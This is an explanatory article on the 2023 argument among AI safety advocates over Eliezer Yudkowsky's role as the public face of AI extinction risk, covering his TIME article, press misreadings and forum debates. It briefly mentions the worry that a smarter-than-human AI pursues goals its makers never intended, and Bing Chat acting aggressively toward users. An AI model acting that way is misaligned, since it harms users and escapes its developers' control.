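# The 2023 dispute within the AI safety community over who should be the public face of AI risk

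## How Yudkowsky became the public face of AI risk in early 2023

AI existential risk, or AI risk, is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently ends human control of the future. The usual worry is that a system smarter than people will pursue goals its makers never intended. The AI safety community, a fairly small group of researchers, writers, funders and activists, had argued about this possibility for about two decades before the idea reached a mass audience in the spring of 2023. Much of that audience heard about it from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher with a blunt manner who thought humanity was almost certainly going to die. The dispute that followed was mostly among people who shared his fear but disagreed about whether he should be the one to voice it.

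People in the AI safety community argued largely on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and many of them use both. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a discussion site, in 2009. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good and that was an early backer of AI safety work.

### Yudkowsky before 2023

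Yudkowsky did not attend high school or college and held no university post, but he had worked on AI risk longer than almost anyone. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a profile later in 2023, TIME counted him among the founders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their creators want, and credited him with hundreds of LessWrong articles on the dangers of AI.

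By 2022 Yudkowsky had mostly given up on solving the problem in time. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. The profile's writer took this as sincere despite the date. His view is fairly described as near-certainty of extinction, since he has not always put the chance of survival at zero. In early 2023 he told interviewers that he would keep fighting, which he would not do if he had no hope at all, and the profile gives his estimate later that year as a 99% chance of extinction.

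### February to May 2023

OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 gave journalists and podcasters a reason to ask where AI was heading. The events that people kept returning to in the later dispute took place within about fourteen weeks.

- 20 February: Bankless' *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an episode of a cryptocurrency podcast. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had meant to finish on crypto and dropped the plan because it felt pointless by then. Adams recorded an introduction warning off any listener who was not ready for an existential crisis.
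- 29 March: the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. (The institute's page carries the date 22 March, but the letter came out a week later.) Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, signed that day, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement from the Quebec institute he founded.
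- 29 March: Yudkowsky's article in TIME, in which he called the letter too weak and asked for an indefinite worldwide halt.
- 30 March: Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an interview lasting 202 minutes. The outline on the Lex Fridman Podcast page gives 52 of them to how AI might kill everyone.
- 30 March: a reporter quoted the TIME article at a White House press briefing.
- 6 April: a LessWrong user, Max H, posted the link to Yudkowsky's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recorded the day after the article came out. Patel's own description, reproduced in *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast*, is that he spent four hours trying to think of reasons why AI might not kill us all while Yudkowsky explained why he was wrong.
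- April: a TED talk, six minutes long and without slides. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* he tells the audience that he learned only on Friday that he needed to be there, that he more or less founded the field, and that he considers himself to have failed. He was not the only speaker on AI at the conference: Gary Marcus (2023), in *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, called there for a global non-profit body to regulate the technology.
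- 1 May: news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies tools like ChatGPT, had left Google. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton, then 75, regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it.
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

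### What the TIME article proposed

Several outlets misreported the article almost at once, so its content needs setting out with some care.

Yudkowsky began with the open letter. He respected its signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but refused to sign because the letter was "asking for too little to solve it." He was worried about AI smarter than humans, not current systems, and argued that nobody can calculate in advance where that threshold lies. He thought that making such a system safe might easily take thirty years, and that a first failure would leave no one alive to learn from it. He therefore concluded that building one "under anything remotely like the current circumstances" would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

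Yudkowsky thought survival would require stopping all large training runs in every country, with no end date and no exemption for governments or militaries. The large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, would have to shut down. Governments would have to cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every GPU sold. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.

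To enforce the moratorium, Yudkowsky wrote, countries should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the agreement. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wrote that diplomats should state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

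The plan calls for governments to use force against a facility, but only at the end of a long list of ordinary regulations. This is still an extraordinary request, because treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and Yudkowsky wanted this one enforced on countries that had not signed. He conceded the point in a note of 31 March and cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

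In the same note, he denied having suggested nuclear strikes. He meant that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after a conventional attack on its datacenter, and he thought the taboo against using nuclear weapons first should stand. In a note from the day before, he had responded to readers who said the plan was a call for violence. He argued that every law ultimately rests on force, that lawful force differs from unlawful force, and that he had only been frank about what the plan would require. He also wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt the proposal.

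His denial about nuclear strikes is consistent with the article, which never proposes using a nuclear weapon. But he put the nuclear part in one long sentence near the end without saying who would fire at whom, and a hurried reader could misunderstand it.

### How others paraphrased it

The headline of Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is harsh but has some basis, since Yudkowsky had ranked one catastrophe as worse than the other. But the second paragraph reported, without basis, that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology." The article quotes his actual sentence further down, so an attentive reader could have caught the mistake. Vice then turned from the proposal to Yudkowsky himself, and described how he had once banned discussion on his forum of a thought experiment about a future AI that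 tortures people who did not help to create it.

Futurism quoted the airstrike line correctly but summarized Yudkowsky's solution as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used. Its writer mentioned that a Bloomberg journalist had called him a "doomer", but concluded that his view might be worth hearing. The title of Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* left out both the treaty and the word "rogue", although the text included "rogue" in capital letters. Its author then said that the only anti-abortion activists he had ever believed were those who planted pipe bombs at clinics. That comparison shifted the subject from airstrikes by states to bombings by private citizens, which Yudkowsky had not proposed.

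A reporter whom The Independent identifies as Peter Doocy gave the best-known paraphrase at a White House briefing. According to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he first asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the open letter's signers wanted. Jean-Pierre gave a standard answer about a blueprint for an AI bill of rights and a "comprehensive process". Doocy then said that an expert from MIRI was predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Jean-Pierre laughed along with the room and remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre responded by referring again to the comprehensive process.

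Doocy, who did not name Yudkowsky, had left out the words "most likely result", which turned a forecast into a certainty. Yudkowsky drops the hedge himself later in the article, where he writes that everyone will die if the work goes ahead. It is unclear why the room laughed, since Doocy had phrased the question as a joke. Still, people who already feared that Yudkowsky made the subject look ridiculous now had a clip of the White House press room laughing at his central claim.

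### How a public face arises

A public face is the person journalists and audiences see as representing a cause, whether or not anyone appointed them. No organisation chose Yudkowsky as its spokesman for these interviews. He was on a break from research at the time, and told the Bankless hosts that he was burned out after twenty years and on something of a sabbatical, "which is why I have time for podcasts."

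Nobody has to plan this process. A host who wants an episode on AI risk finds someone who has already talked about it elsewhere. An earlier interview shows that the guest can fill two hours, and it supplies most of the questions. Other hosts then learn of the guest from the new episode. Expertise helps at the start, but later invitations depend largely on already being known. Hosts who search this way won't find a researcher who has never given an interview, however good the research is.

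Yudkowsky suited the role unusually well. He could state his claim in a sentence, hosts could prepare from his huge body of writing, and he had free time and was willing to accept invitations. He told TIME that he had gone on Bankless thinking he would be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", and that when the hosts took him seriously he decided to make more such appearances. Friends had also been telling him that people outside the technology industry, on first hearing that AI might cause extinction, tended to reply that maybe nobody should build it. He told Patel that he had always assumed a halt had no popular support, and that now that this was in doubt, it seemed foolish not to try calling for one.

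Yudkowsky said the reception of his Bankless appearance led him to accept more invitations. Doocy quoted the article within a day, and Patel took his opening question from it. The short notice of the TED invitation makes it reasonable to guess that the article led to that too. Yudkowsky also appeared on *Hold These Truths*, the podcast of Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas. Even disagreement added to his standing. When Bankless invited the economist Robin Hanson to argue the other side, the subtitle of the episode, *We're Not Going to Die*, was about why Eliezer Yudkowsky is wrong. Podcasters kept inviting him after 2023, and the notes to Sam Harris' *Episode 434* credit him with "a major role in shaping the public conversation about smarter-than-human AI."

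Yudkowsky was the most visible of several voices on AI risk, and for about two months, until Hinton left Google, he had few rivals as the person to quote on extinction. But the open letter made news without him, and Hinton's departure had nothing to do with podcasts. LessWrong's *Public Reactions to AI*, a running list of posts about notable responses to AI, has Yudkowsky in four of its titles and Hinton and Bengio in two each. That is a modest lead on a website he founded.

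### What his allies began to ask

LessWrong users were at first more excited than alarmed. Max H was glad to see Yudkowsky on "a real media blitz tour". In the thread *Widening Overton Window*, named after the range of ideas the public treats as respectable, users collected the week's events and discussed how to make the most of them.

Some commenters in the same discussions had doubts. One in the thread thought that public interest would soon fade and that people were looking for "serious-seeming" figures to tell them what to think, so anyone with academic credentials should speak up now. Another expected American politics to split the subject into camps for slowing down and racing ahead, which would make AI companies hostile to safety work. A third remembered that the conversation about Covid had also been hopeful for the first few months, before it became politicized. Under Max H's post,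 a reader wished that Yudkowsky had spent those hours on a complete paper with references.

People in the AI safety community could agree with Yudkowsky about the danger and still wonder whether his pessimism won listeners over or put them off, and whether he spoke for the field or only for its gloomiest wing. Replacing him with a professor would have meant finding one who was willing and would be better on camera. Some people also wanted to separate the cause from effective altruism, whose reputation had suffered when FTX, a crypto exchange run by one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. Complaining about Yudkowsky's appearances was also awkward, because he had simply accepted invitations from the programmes' hosts and it was far from clear who had the standing to tell him to stop.

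## The argument that his prominence did harm, and the first replies

Seth Herd admired Yudkowsky's work but argued that his prominence did harm. Herd had a doctorate in cognitive psychology, had researched cognitive biases, and now worked on AI safety. In April 2023 he published *AI scares and changing public beliefs* on LessWrong. That post and his comments on other threads make up the most complete early version of the argument.

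Herd's post is also hopeful. He expected AI systems to frighten the public again and was looking forward to the next scare, because he thought each one would give the AI safety community a hearing, though one it could easily waste. Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, had recently caused a furor in the press by behaving aggressively toward users, and Herd thought the episode had moved some sceptics. He mentioned Gary Marcus and Russ Roberts, whose podcast EconTalk reaches an older and more conservative audience.

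Herd's account of how to waste it amounts to four steps, though he never lists them. First, a speaker states a conclusion with near-certainty. Second, listeners who don't know the speaker's assumptions think the speaker is arrogant. Third, they dismiss the speaker, and then the claim. Finally, people in their circle come to share this disbelief and reward it in one another. Herd called the result polarization, meaning that opinion hardens into opposed camps over AI risk itself, whether or not the camps match political parties.

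### How near-certainty sounds to a stranger

Herd conceded that Yudkowsky might be rational to give 99% odds of doom under certain assumptions. But he thought audiences would not listen long enough to hear those assumptions: "They'll just move on with their busy day, and assume he's crazy."

Suppose a speaker puts the chance of extinction at 99% if companies soon build a superhuman AI using methods like today's. A listener who accepts this estimate, but thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will build such an AI and sees no danger otherwise, should put the overall risk at about 50%. A listener who misses the condition will think the speaker put the overall risk at 99%.

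Herd thought that overstated certainty offends in two ways. It implies that anyone who disagrees must be an idiot, and it makes it easy for the listener to think the same of the speaker, since nobody could really be that certain. In the discussion under his post, he gave the example of a tweet in which Yudkowsky listed ten reasons why AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, starting with the fact that nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity. Herd thought the list was brilliant until he noticed that Yudkowsky had called the reasons "obvious". Another user replied that if "obvious" is an insult to everyone who disagrees, it is hard to see how anyone could refute an argument without giving offence. Herd answered that the word was typical of Yudkowsky's general attitude, which his own friends outside the community tended to find insufferable.

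Some readers reacted to the certainty as Herd had feared, but they were LessWrong users rather than strangers. In the site's discussion of the TIME article, a person who worked full-time on AI risk objected to Yudkowsky's statement that everyone will die if the work goes ahead. This person wrote that no existing argument was rigorous enough to support such a claim without any stated uncertainty. Someone asked whether executives who talk as if humanity will obviously survive should have to add disclaimers too. The critic said yes, and the questioner then conceded that Yudkowsky should have added some. Another LessWrong user later traced their doubts about Yudkowsky's judgement to the same article, citing overconfidence as one reason.

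In his second step, Herd treats the problem as one of translation, where a reasonable estimate sounds like hubris to people who lack the context. This does not fit the LessWrong critics well. They knew the assumptions and still thought the estimate was wrong, so a better explanation would not have satisfied them.

One defender thought certainty was appropriate in an emergency, arguing that someone who believes there may be a lion in the bush should tell the tribe to back away and save the nuanced discussion for the campfire. The critic replied that people can avoid a lion by reflex, but nobody will get through something as complicated as AI without understanding it carefully. Another user pointed out that the bush may also contain things the tribe needs. The analogy works for a warning, but Yudkowsky was also asking for a treaty and a willingness to bomb datacenters, and governments usually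 deliberate before doing such things.

For contrast, Herd cited an EconTalk interview in which Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, explained the risk of extinction in what Herd called a sensible, gentle way. Hoel did not switch to lesser harms such as bias or job losses, and Roberts, previously a firm sceptic, seemed to Herd pretty much won over. So Herd did not object to talk of extinction, but wanted a different manner and less stated confidence. The interview is limited evidence for his view, however, because by Herd's own account the news was changing sceptics' minds at the time, and Roberts might have been persuaded by a less gentle guest too.

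### The comparison with climate change

Herd used American opinion on climate change as an example of the harm bad persuasion can do, citing a 2013 study by Deborah Lynn Guber of party polarization over global warming. He wrote that as the evidence accumulated and the experts converged, half of the public became substantially more sceptical that humans were causing the change. He wanted the AI safety community to avoid the same outcome.

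Herd admitted that the reasons for the shift are unclear. He doubted that the cause was the backfire effect, in which evidence against a belief makes people hold it more firmly, because the effect seems to occur only in some situations. He blamed a combination of biases. People gain socially by sharing the important beliefs of those around them, so they drift toward thoughts that will earn approval, and supporting arguments come to mind more easily than opposing ones. Opposing arguments also become unpleasant to think about, so people avoid them.

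This is a plausible account of the climate case, but the speaker's tone plays almost no part in it. If people believe what their group rewards, what matters is which group has adopted the belief, and a courteous scientist will do about as badly as a rude one. The most famous American climate campaigner, Al Gore, had been a Democratic vice president and presidential candidate. Yudkowsky had no comparable tie to a party, and Herd himself noted that the public's views on AI risk were weakly held and did not follow existing tribal lines. The climate case shows how hard it is to win people back once a belief has become a sign of group membership, but it provides little evidence about whether one blunt speaker on podcasts can make it one.

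Climate science also had nearly everything that Yudkowsky's critics wanted for AI risk. Its main messengers were credentialed scientists who published reports full of carefully graded uncertainty and who largely agreed with one another, and opinion split regardless. So the comparison gives little reason to expect that replacing Yudkowsky with a professor would have prevented polarization. (The AI experts didn't even agree, which presumably made things harder.)

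Commenters under Herd's post raised two further differences. Fossil fuel companies had deliberately funded doubt about the science. One user wasn't sure that AI companies would do so on the same scale, since Google, Microsoft and Meta, though rich and powerful, did not depend on AI for all their revenue. Herd agreed that deliberate misinformation mattered, and added that an executive whose job depends on believing a product is safe can mislead the public without lying.

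The other commenter had spent years reading a blog that analysed statistical errors in reconstructions of past climates. Some of the scientists had become defensive because they feared that right-wing media would use any admission of error to support sceptics. The commenter wrote that their fear was justified, but he still preferred honesty. Another user thought that people notice when someone shades the truth for a good cause, and trust that person less afterwards. That is also a lesson from the climate debate, and it is a reason to prefer a speaker who says exactly what he thinks, even if this lowers support in the polls.

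### "Step aside"

Herd almost certainly wrote a comment that was harsher than his post, since the commenter mentioned having published a post about polarization the day before. He was replying to another LessWrong user, who had written that MIRI, having sought mass attention, was now handling it carelessly. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's podcast appearances had been so bad that they were doing much more harm than good, and that he should "step aside as the public face of AGI alignment" or get much better at it quickly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what a human mind can.)

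In his comment, Herd bluntly criticized Yudkowsky's performance but was kind about nearly everything else. He wrote that he loved Yudkowsky and valued his work tremendously, but that this was not Yudkowsky's area, and that he could not imagine where a man in such despair would find the energy to improve. He also acknowledged that somebody had to do the interviews and that Yudkowsky was the one being invited.

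Herd based his argument on the reactions of people he knew outside the community, which ranged from bad to actively irritated with the whole topic. Others in the discussion had heard different reactions. One had a friend who had never read LessWrong and was now blogging about why we are all going to die, and a wife with no particular interest in AI who was seeing TikTok videos to the same effect. Both accounts could easily be right, because the same episode can irritate some listeners and frighten others, and each commenter was describing the people they happened to know.

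One participant compared the most upvoted Reddit comments on Lex Fridman's podcast episodes with Yudkowsky and with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The top comments on Yudkowsky were mostly favourable. One listener found the episode dark and was struck by the difference in speed between computers and brains. Another thought Yudkowsky was brilliant within his niche, and a third was glad to hear an extreme voice to balance the optimism about AI. Under the Altman episode, people complained about his voice and about how often he seemed to dodge technical questions.

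The person who collected the comments admitted that this was not a great way to sample opinion. The top comments on a fan forum come from people who finished the episode and cared enough to vote. They leave out anyone who switched off after ten minutes thinking Yudkowsky was crazy, which is the kind of listener Herd was worried about. Altman is also an odd comparison. As a critic in the thread pointed out, a chief executive has to be coy about his company's plans, and being more candid than he is doesn't make someone a good advocate. The critic preferred to cite a hostile tweet with 50,000 views, which probably mattered more than all the Reddit comments combined. The collector replied that 50,000 views was relatively little for a tweet.

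The comparison provides a counterexample to the claim that everyone outside the community reacted badly. The person who made it also concluded that Yudkowsky comes across as pretty weird but transparently genuine in a way that other spokespeople do not, and that this has a value of its own. Herd's argument doesn't account for this because he assumes that a listener who finds a speaker strange will trust him less. But strangeness can also suggest that the speaker isn't selling anything, which a listener used to executives may find refreshing.

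Not everyone in the discussion thought polarization would be so bad. One user said it was foolish to try to avoid it, because it would bring half the population onto their side and next year's news might win over the rest. Another replied that the support of half the population would be enough to make alignment researchers feel important but not enough to pass anything. Herd mainly feared losing half the experts, who would harden their opposition out of irritation and leave policy gridlocked, as it was on climate. The pessimists have the stronger argument, at least for Yudkowsky's own proposal, because winning over half a country would do little to secure the worldwide treaty it requires.

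### Whether dislike of Yudkowsky spread to his cause

The argument that people who dislike a speaker will reject his claim was made most directly after the TIME article, when a LessWrong commenter called Yudkowsky "obnoxious, arrogant, and most importantly, disliked". The commenter wrote that the more Yudkowsky tied himself to AI risk in the public imagination, the less seriously the public would take the risk.

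This critic also admired Yudkowsky, thought him massively underrated and a much better thinker than most people, and described having felt the same dread about a daughter's future that he had written about. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's unpopularity made him a poor choice for this particular job, but did not count it as one of his flaws.

Another user replied, "Who else is gonna write the article?" As far as this user could tell, nobody else was stating the seriousness of the situation so starkly in public. The critics were comparing Yudkowsky with an imaginary speaker who had the same message and a better manner. But if no such person had offered TIME an article, his only had to be better than none. The critic agreed that somebody needed to speak loudly, but still wished the article had not appeared.

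Yudkowsky's TIME article misled some people who were already worried about AI. One LessWrong user feared that its "call for violence" would make the whole field look foolish, but withdrew the phrase after others disputed it. Another said Yudkowsky had called for nuclear strikes, then reread the article and took that back. Both corrected themselves because they were on a forum where people argued with them, but most TIME readers were not on such a forum.

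On the EA Forum, jacquesthibs (2023) posted a link to the article and excerpts from it under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. In a comment, jacquesthibs expected the article to fail and in the end "just alienate people". It would also damage the field's credibility, particularly with people who were sympathetic to safety work but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. A user called lilly doubted this and suggested showing the article to some friends or relatives to find out.

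Later that day, lilly reported the results of sending the article to four friends she considered smart and reasonable. None of them was involved in effective altruism, worked on AI or lived in the San Francisco Bay Area.

- The first found it hard to understand why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took seriously that experts thought it possible, and favoured slowing development drastically until the right safety measures were in place.
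- The second agreed that something very powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving is dangerous, and wanted safeguards. But this friend found the article overwrought, thought there were links missing, such as why an AI would want our atoms, and was reminded of Descartes' ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the idea of God alone.
- The third found the article hard to argue with, compared disagreeing with Yudkowsky to an anti-vaxxer arguing with virologists, and thought it pretty obvious that we should slow down.
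- The fourth thought that Yudkowsky knew vastly more about the subject but that his tone was a little over the top, again because of missing links. This friend still expected AI to make the world better, and wanted more safeguards all the same.

Two of the four friends disliked the tone, but neither rejected the warning, and all four came to want slower development or more safeguards. The argument that his prominence did harm fails here at the step from disliking the speaker to rejecting the claim. The reason seems to be source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy an audience judges a speaker to be. The third and fourth friends deferred to Yudkowsky as an expert, even though he had no degree and most of the field disagreed with his odds. Appearing in TIME may have helped. Both friends who disliked the tone also complained about gaps in the argument, which suggests the two complaints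 were related, since readers forgive alarm more easily when they can see what justifies it.

Four friends are a very small sample, and lilly said they were not representative of TIME's readers. She had discussed AI risk with only one of them before, so she doubted that they were trying to please her. But they had read a short article carefully because a friend asked them to, while Herd was thinking of people who hear part of a podcast on a busy day. The friends also didn't read a calmer article on the same subject, so the test can't show whether someone else would have persuaded them more. Her summary doesn't include any opinion on the airstrikes, the part of the article that caused most of the controversy.

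It was still better evidence than anyone else in the thread had. Some people were grateful for it, but Wil Perkins strongly disagreed with showing the article to outsiders, because it might put them off effective altruism. Lilly replied that TIME had a print readership of 1.6 million, that the article never mentioned effective altruism, and that her friends had been open to its ideas.

ThomasW, another user in the EA Forum thread, questioned whether Yudkowsky's reputation could still affect how the public saw other advocates. One discredited advocate might have damaged all the others when only a few major news articles existed on the subject. But Hinton, Marcus, Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were now all talking about the risks, and ThomasW thought the public was less and less likely to lump them together as "the AI x-risk people". This judgement was a little early, since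 Hinton had not yet left Google, but it was a good prediction of the following months. It also suggests that any harm from having Yudkowsky as the main voice was greatest in February and March and shrank as others spoke up.

Titotal, a regular critic of Yudkowsky, worried that if years went by with no apocalypse, everyone else who had warned about AI would look like a luddite or a fearmonger. RobertM replied that this was an empirical claim about public relations that did not seem obviously correct, and that people should say what they believe instead of managing how others see them. The first point is fair, but it applies to both sides, as neither had any data. Titotal then had no problem with Yudkowsky writing the article, given his beliefs, but still objected to the proposals because titotal thought those beliefs were wrong.

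A little over a day after predicting that the article would alienate people, jacquesthibs wrote that things had blown up far more than he had expected. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had just followed Yudkowsky on Twitter, and jacquesthibs was beginning to see a path to much more investment in alignment. A Twitter follow is weak evidence too, but the episode shows how little anyone knew that week about the article's effect.

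### AI developers as the offended audience

Herd wrote that he was repeatedly amazed by how easy it was to convince laypeople that AI might be an existential threat, and by how hard it was to convince experts in machine learning or cognitive science. This fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument, because it suggests that the general public was never the main problem. Herd cared about the experts because the public takes its cues from them. He later added that if people in the field saw no danger, governments would follow them and pass rules that looked protective but did little.

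Herd had tried a gentle approach with one such expert, a close friend who had worked at DeepMind. Their first real exchange about AI risk went badly. Herd then made an effort to listen and stay calm, and they worked out where they disagreed. The friend thought that dangerous AI was about thirty years away, if it ever came, and that people who kept talking about extinction seemed like a cult. Herd does not claim to have changed his friend's mind.

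One AI developer in the EA Forum thread, TeddyW, was plainly offended by the article's account of why people in the industry carry on. According to TeddyW, Yudkowsky was claiming that developers believe they are about to kill everyone and continue only because their competitors would do so anyway. TeddyW said that developers did not believe Yudkowsky's predictions and thought AI would do great good. "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be," TeddyW wrote.

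Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, accepted that TeddyW was speaking honestly for many people, but said he knew from experience that many others in machine learning thought AI was likely to kill everyone and built it anyway. TeddyW said they had never met anyone so depraved, and suspected that MIRI had talked itself into an echo chamber. Another user, Linch, could not think of anyone working on AGI who put the chance of doom above 50%, but fairly often talked to people at companies like OpenAI and DeepMind who put it between 0.1% and 10%. Linch did not think there was a very large moral difference between working on AGI at those odds and doing so at odds above 50%.

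This is close to the outcome Herd feared, with an expert hardening their position and dismissing the other side as a closed circle. But TeddyW was reacting to an accusation about motives, not to a number or a tone of voice, and a soft-spoken professor who made the same accusation would probably have caused the same offence.

Some people also had reason to organise against a global moratorium no matter who proposed it. One LessWrong reader, who put the risk of ruin from AI at about 1%, said they would openly oppose Yudkowsky's plan for one unless governments also spent far more on research into extending life and raising human intelligence. The reader considered the plan deranged at a 1% risk but thought everyone should support something like it if the risk were above 50%. They thought this position was fairly mainstream among effective accelerationists, a loose online movement in favour of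 building AI faster.

Herd recognised that the camps already existed among intellectuals. He thought sceptical experts had come to dislike the whole idea of doom after years of hearing forceful arguments for it. Their dismissals drove people like Herd "kind of nuts", so those people argued more forcefully, which annoyed the experts further. Yudkowsky had contributed to that cycle for two decades. His podcast appearances in April 2023 may have made it worse, but it would have continued without them.

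How much this mattered depended on what one wanted from AI developers. Brian Tomasik, a writer on the EA Forum, described two strategies: to speed up safety research while staying friendly with the big AI companies, or to get governments to slow AI down even if that made the companies furious. Tomasik thought the article served the second, because developers would have to comply, whether or not they felt insulted, if the public and the national-security world became worried enough. Under the first strategy, which jacquesthibs seemed to favor, offending any engineer was a setback.

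Users in another LessWrong discussion similarly disagreed about whether Yudkowsky is bad at public relations at all. One user argued that without him, far fewer people would be convinced of the problem. The user acknowledged that many people dislike him but considered this mostly irrelevant, because those who like him do so enough to donate to his foundation and to others he inspired. Someone replied that the intelligent and powerful people who dislike him are the ones to worry about, since in this field even a small hostile group could do potentially world-ending harm.

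### Did he provoke more hostility than other advocates?

In a later comment, under the transcript of Yudkowsky's TED talk, Herd explained why he blamed Yudkowsky himself and not just the message. He often heard other commentators bring up Yudkowsky's statements with obvious anger, but not those of Geoffrey Hinton, Stephen Hawking or Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute. All three had received real press attention and had put the argument in more general and less strident terms. Herd concluded that Yudkowsky was making a systematic mistake.

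Herd himself noticed that Yudkowsky, as the most prominent voice, would be attacked the most anyway. Herd thought the effect he was observing was stronger than that, but did not explain how he could tell.

But the number of angry reactions depends on both the size of the audience and the share of it that gets angry. If, hypothetically, five million people heard Yudkowsky, half a million heard Tegmark, and 1% of each audience were furious, Yudkowsky would have infuriated 50,000 people and Tegmark 5,000. Someone in Herd's position would run into ten times as much anger about Yudkowsky, although both men had infuriated the same share of their listeners.

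Counting angry reactions per listener would not be enough to make the comparison fair, because Yudkowsky and Hinton had different audiences and different messages. Only Yudkowsky had asked states to be willing to bomb datacenters. Critics who dislike the whole idea of AI risk will also quote its most extreme advocate, since he is the easiest to ridicule. If Yudkowsky had stayed out of public view, the same critics might have quoted Tegmark instead. In that case, Yudkowsky attracted existing hostility without adding to it, and may even have diverted some of it from other advocates.

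A fair test would randomly assign viewers to five groups. One would watch Yudkowsky make the case, and another would watch Hinton make it from the same script. Two more would watch the same men use a script that replaced the 99% with a serious possibility, and the last would watch something unrelated. Yudkowsky should do worse with both scripts if the harm comes from him, while both men should do worse with the confident script if it comes from the certainty. The researchers would have to ask about AI risk as well as the speaker, because lilly's friends had shown that people can dislike the tone and accept the point. They would also need to look at the spread of answers, because Herd was worried that a talk could frighten half its audience and harden the other half, which can leave the average unchanged.

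Neither Herd nor his opponents had anything like this. One commenter under his post, however, recommended starting with surveys and had already helped run one on how well different public warnings worked.

### Rudeness to hosts and allies

Some complaints were about Yudkowsky's manner rather than his probabilities. He had talked to the host of Accursed Farms, a YouTube channel best known for videos about games, who doubted that AI was really intelligent. The LessWrong post *Linkpost for Accursed Farms discussion debate with AI expert* said the conversation had not gone well. Yudkowsky spent most of it asking questions to find the root of the host's doubts, apparently to learn how to talk to a new kind of audience. The post predicted that his interviews would be more successful if he were more polite, interrupted less and did not become so exasperated. This is a more modest version of the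 harm argument, and it is easier to act on because he could follow the advice without changing his views.

A later dispute on LessWrong concerned Yudkowsky's behaviour toward his own side. One user argued that many prolific writers in the community snap at strangers online, but that Yudkowsky stands out because he insults his allies. The user meant above all effective altruists, whose donors had supported MIRI heavily and whose organisations had paid for much of the field. In the user's view, publicly insulting them was unlikely to succeed politically and cast doubt on whether he was suited to be a public communicator at all.

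One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought the word "allies" assumed what was in dispute, since Yudkowsky did not regard effective altruism as a good ally. This defender added that almost anyone who spends years arguing online ends up snapping at people, and that Yudkowsky rarely did so outside forum comments. Another person, whom the defender had accused of the same habit, protested and estimated that Yudkowsky's typical LessWrong comment was about as abrasive as the worst 2% of that person's own. A second defender mentioned an essay in which Yudkowsky had tried to stop effective altruists from blaming themselves for the fraud at FTX. Yudkowsky's critic thought that even the essay was Yudkowsky's way of distancing himself from the scandal.

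This kind of rudeness in Yudkowsky's forum comments can make people less willing to help him, defend him or tell him that an interview went badly. It can hardly have turned the public against worrying about AI risk, because people who know him only from television or podcasts never see those comments.

*Please be serious*, a more recent post on the EA Forum, argued that Yudkowsky harmed the movement even when he behaved well. He had accepted an offer of $10,000 to appear on the podcast Doom Debates against an anonymous "AI lab director", who interrupted, yelled and swore. The writer granted that Yudkowsky may have looked sane by comparison, but thought he might have been wrong to agree to the debate, because respected public figures are choosy about whom they appear with. The writer was objecting to the same willingness to accept invitations that had made Yudkowsky the public face of AI risk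 in 2023.

### The Ezra Klein interview

In 2025 Yudkowsky had a chance to show whether he had improved. He discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast with a large, mostly liberal audience. The show notes introduce him with two questions that would have fit in Herd's post: what makes him so certain, and why he thinks he has not persuaded more people.

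LessWrong users disagreed about how Klein's interview with Yudkowsky went. One called it pretty much the ideal Yudkowsky interview for outsiders and planned to send it to sceptical acquaintances. Klein was sympathetic, had clearly prepared, and kept the conversation from getting stuck on any one point.

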